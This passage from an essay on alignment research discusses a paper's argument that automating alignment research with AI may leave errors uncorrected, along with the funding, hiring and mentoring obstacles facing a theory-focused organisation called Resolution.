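Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because the correction might come only after developers have deployed a dangerous AI.

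This argument is about what could happen, and the paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. It suggests ways to find out, such as giving AI the notes from a finished research project that it hasn't seen and checking how well it continues the work. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is hard to say how much worse AI research would be. Human alignment research also relies on shared assumptions, and a group of three to five people who all learned from the same originator might share nearly all of theirs.

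The best remedies Bowkis and colleagues offer are better predictions of how training generalises and better scalable oversight. Both are open research problems, and existing methods such as debate and amplification don't yet handle evidence with shared weaknesses. So automation may depend on progress in the kind of work it is supposed to speed up. People could still make progress gradually by using AI on the parts they can check, but they would need some good conceptual researchers from the start. Resolution's founders cited the argument when they launched it and said they weren't confident that automation would work in time.

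### The obstacles that would remain

Money helps experienced theorists, who can now earn a good salary without a university job or a long list of conference papers. Doctoral students gain much less, because Resolution wants people with a doctorate or a record of rigorous research, and students still have to choose a thesis topic that leads to one or the other.

Coefficient Giving tied the second part of the grant to hiring and computing, so a director with no results after a year may be able to continue. But Resolution plans to raise much larger sums after demonstrating success, and future funders will find conceptual progress as hard to judge as present ones do. Computer-checked proofs would let funders confirm that a theorem is true, but funders would still have to decide whether the theorem matters.

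AI labour might do more for programmes that depend on one person. Talented people tend to leave to pursue their own ideas, but an AI agent will work on whatever its user assigns, so an originator with no colleagues could use agents to test variants and prove lemmas. Resolution also wants to collect data on how experts choose research questions, so that models can learn to choose them. If that worked, it would preserve some of the tacit knowledge that a programme now loses when its originator leaves. Its founders admit they don't know how to transfer this skill to AI.

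Money and automation do little to relieve the shortage of mentors in the near term, and a large employer that hires experienced people without training new ones could make it worse. AI could perhaps teach beginners the background mathematics, which would leave mentors more time to teach what only they know.

Higher pay for theory won't change the minds of researchers who have decided that other work is more useful, though some might reconsider if AI made theory much faster. Resolution's hiring will provide some evidence of how many such researchers there are. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, but doesn't match the equity at leading AI companies. If it struggles to hire good theorists, a lack of funding was probably not the main obstacle. If many people leave better-paid empirical work to join, that would suggest quite a few researchers had wanted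 to do theory and had nowhere to do it.
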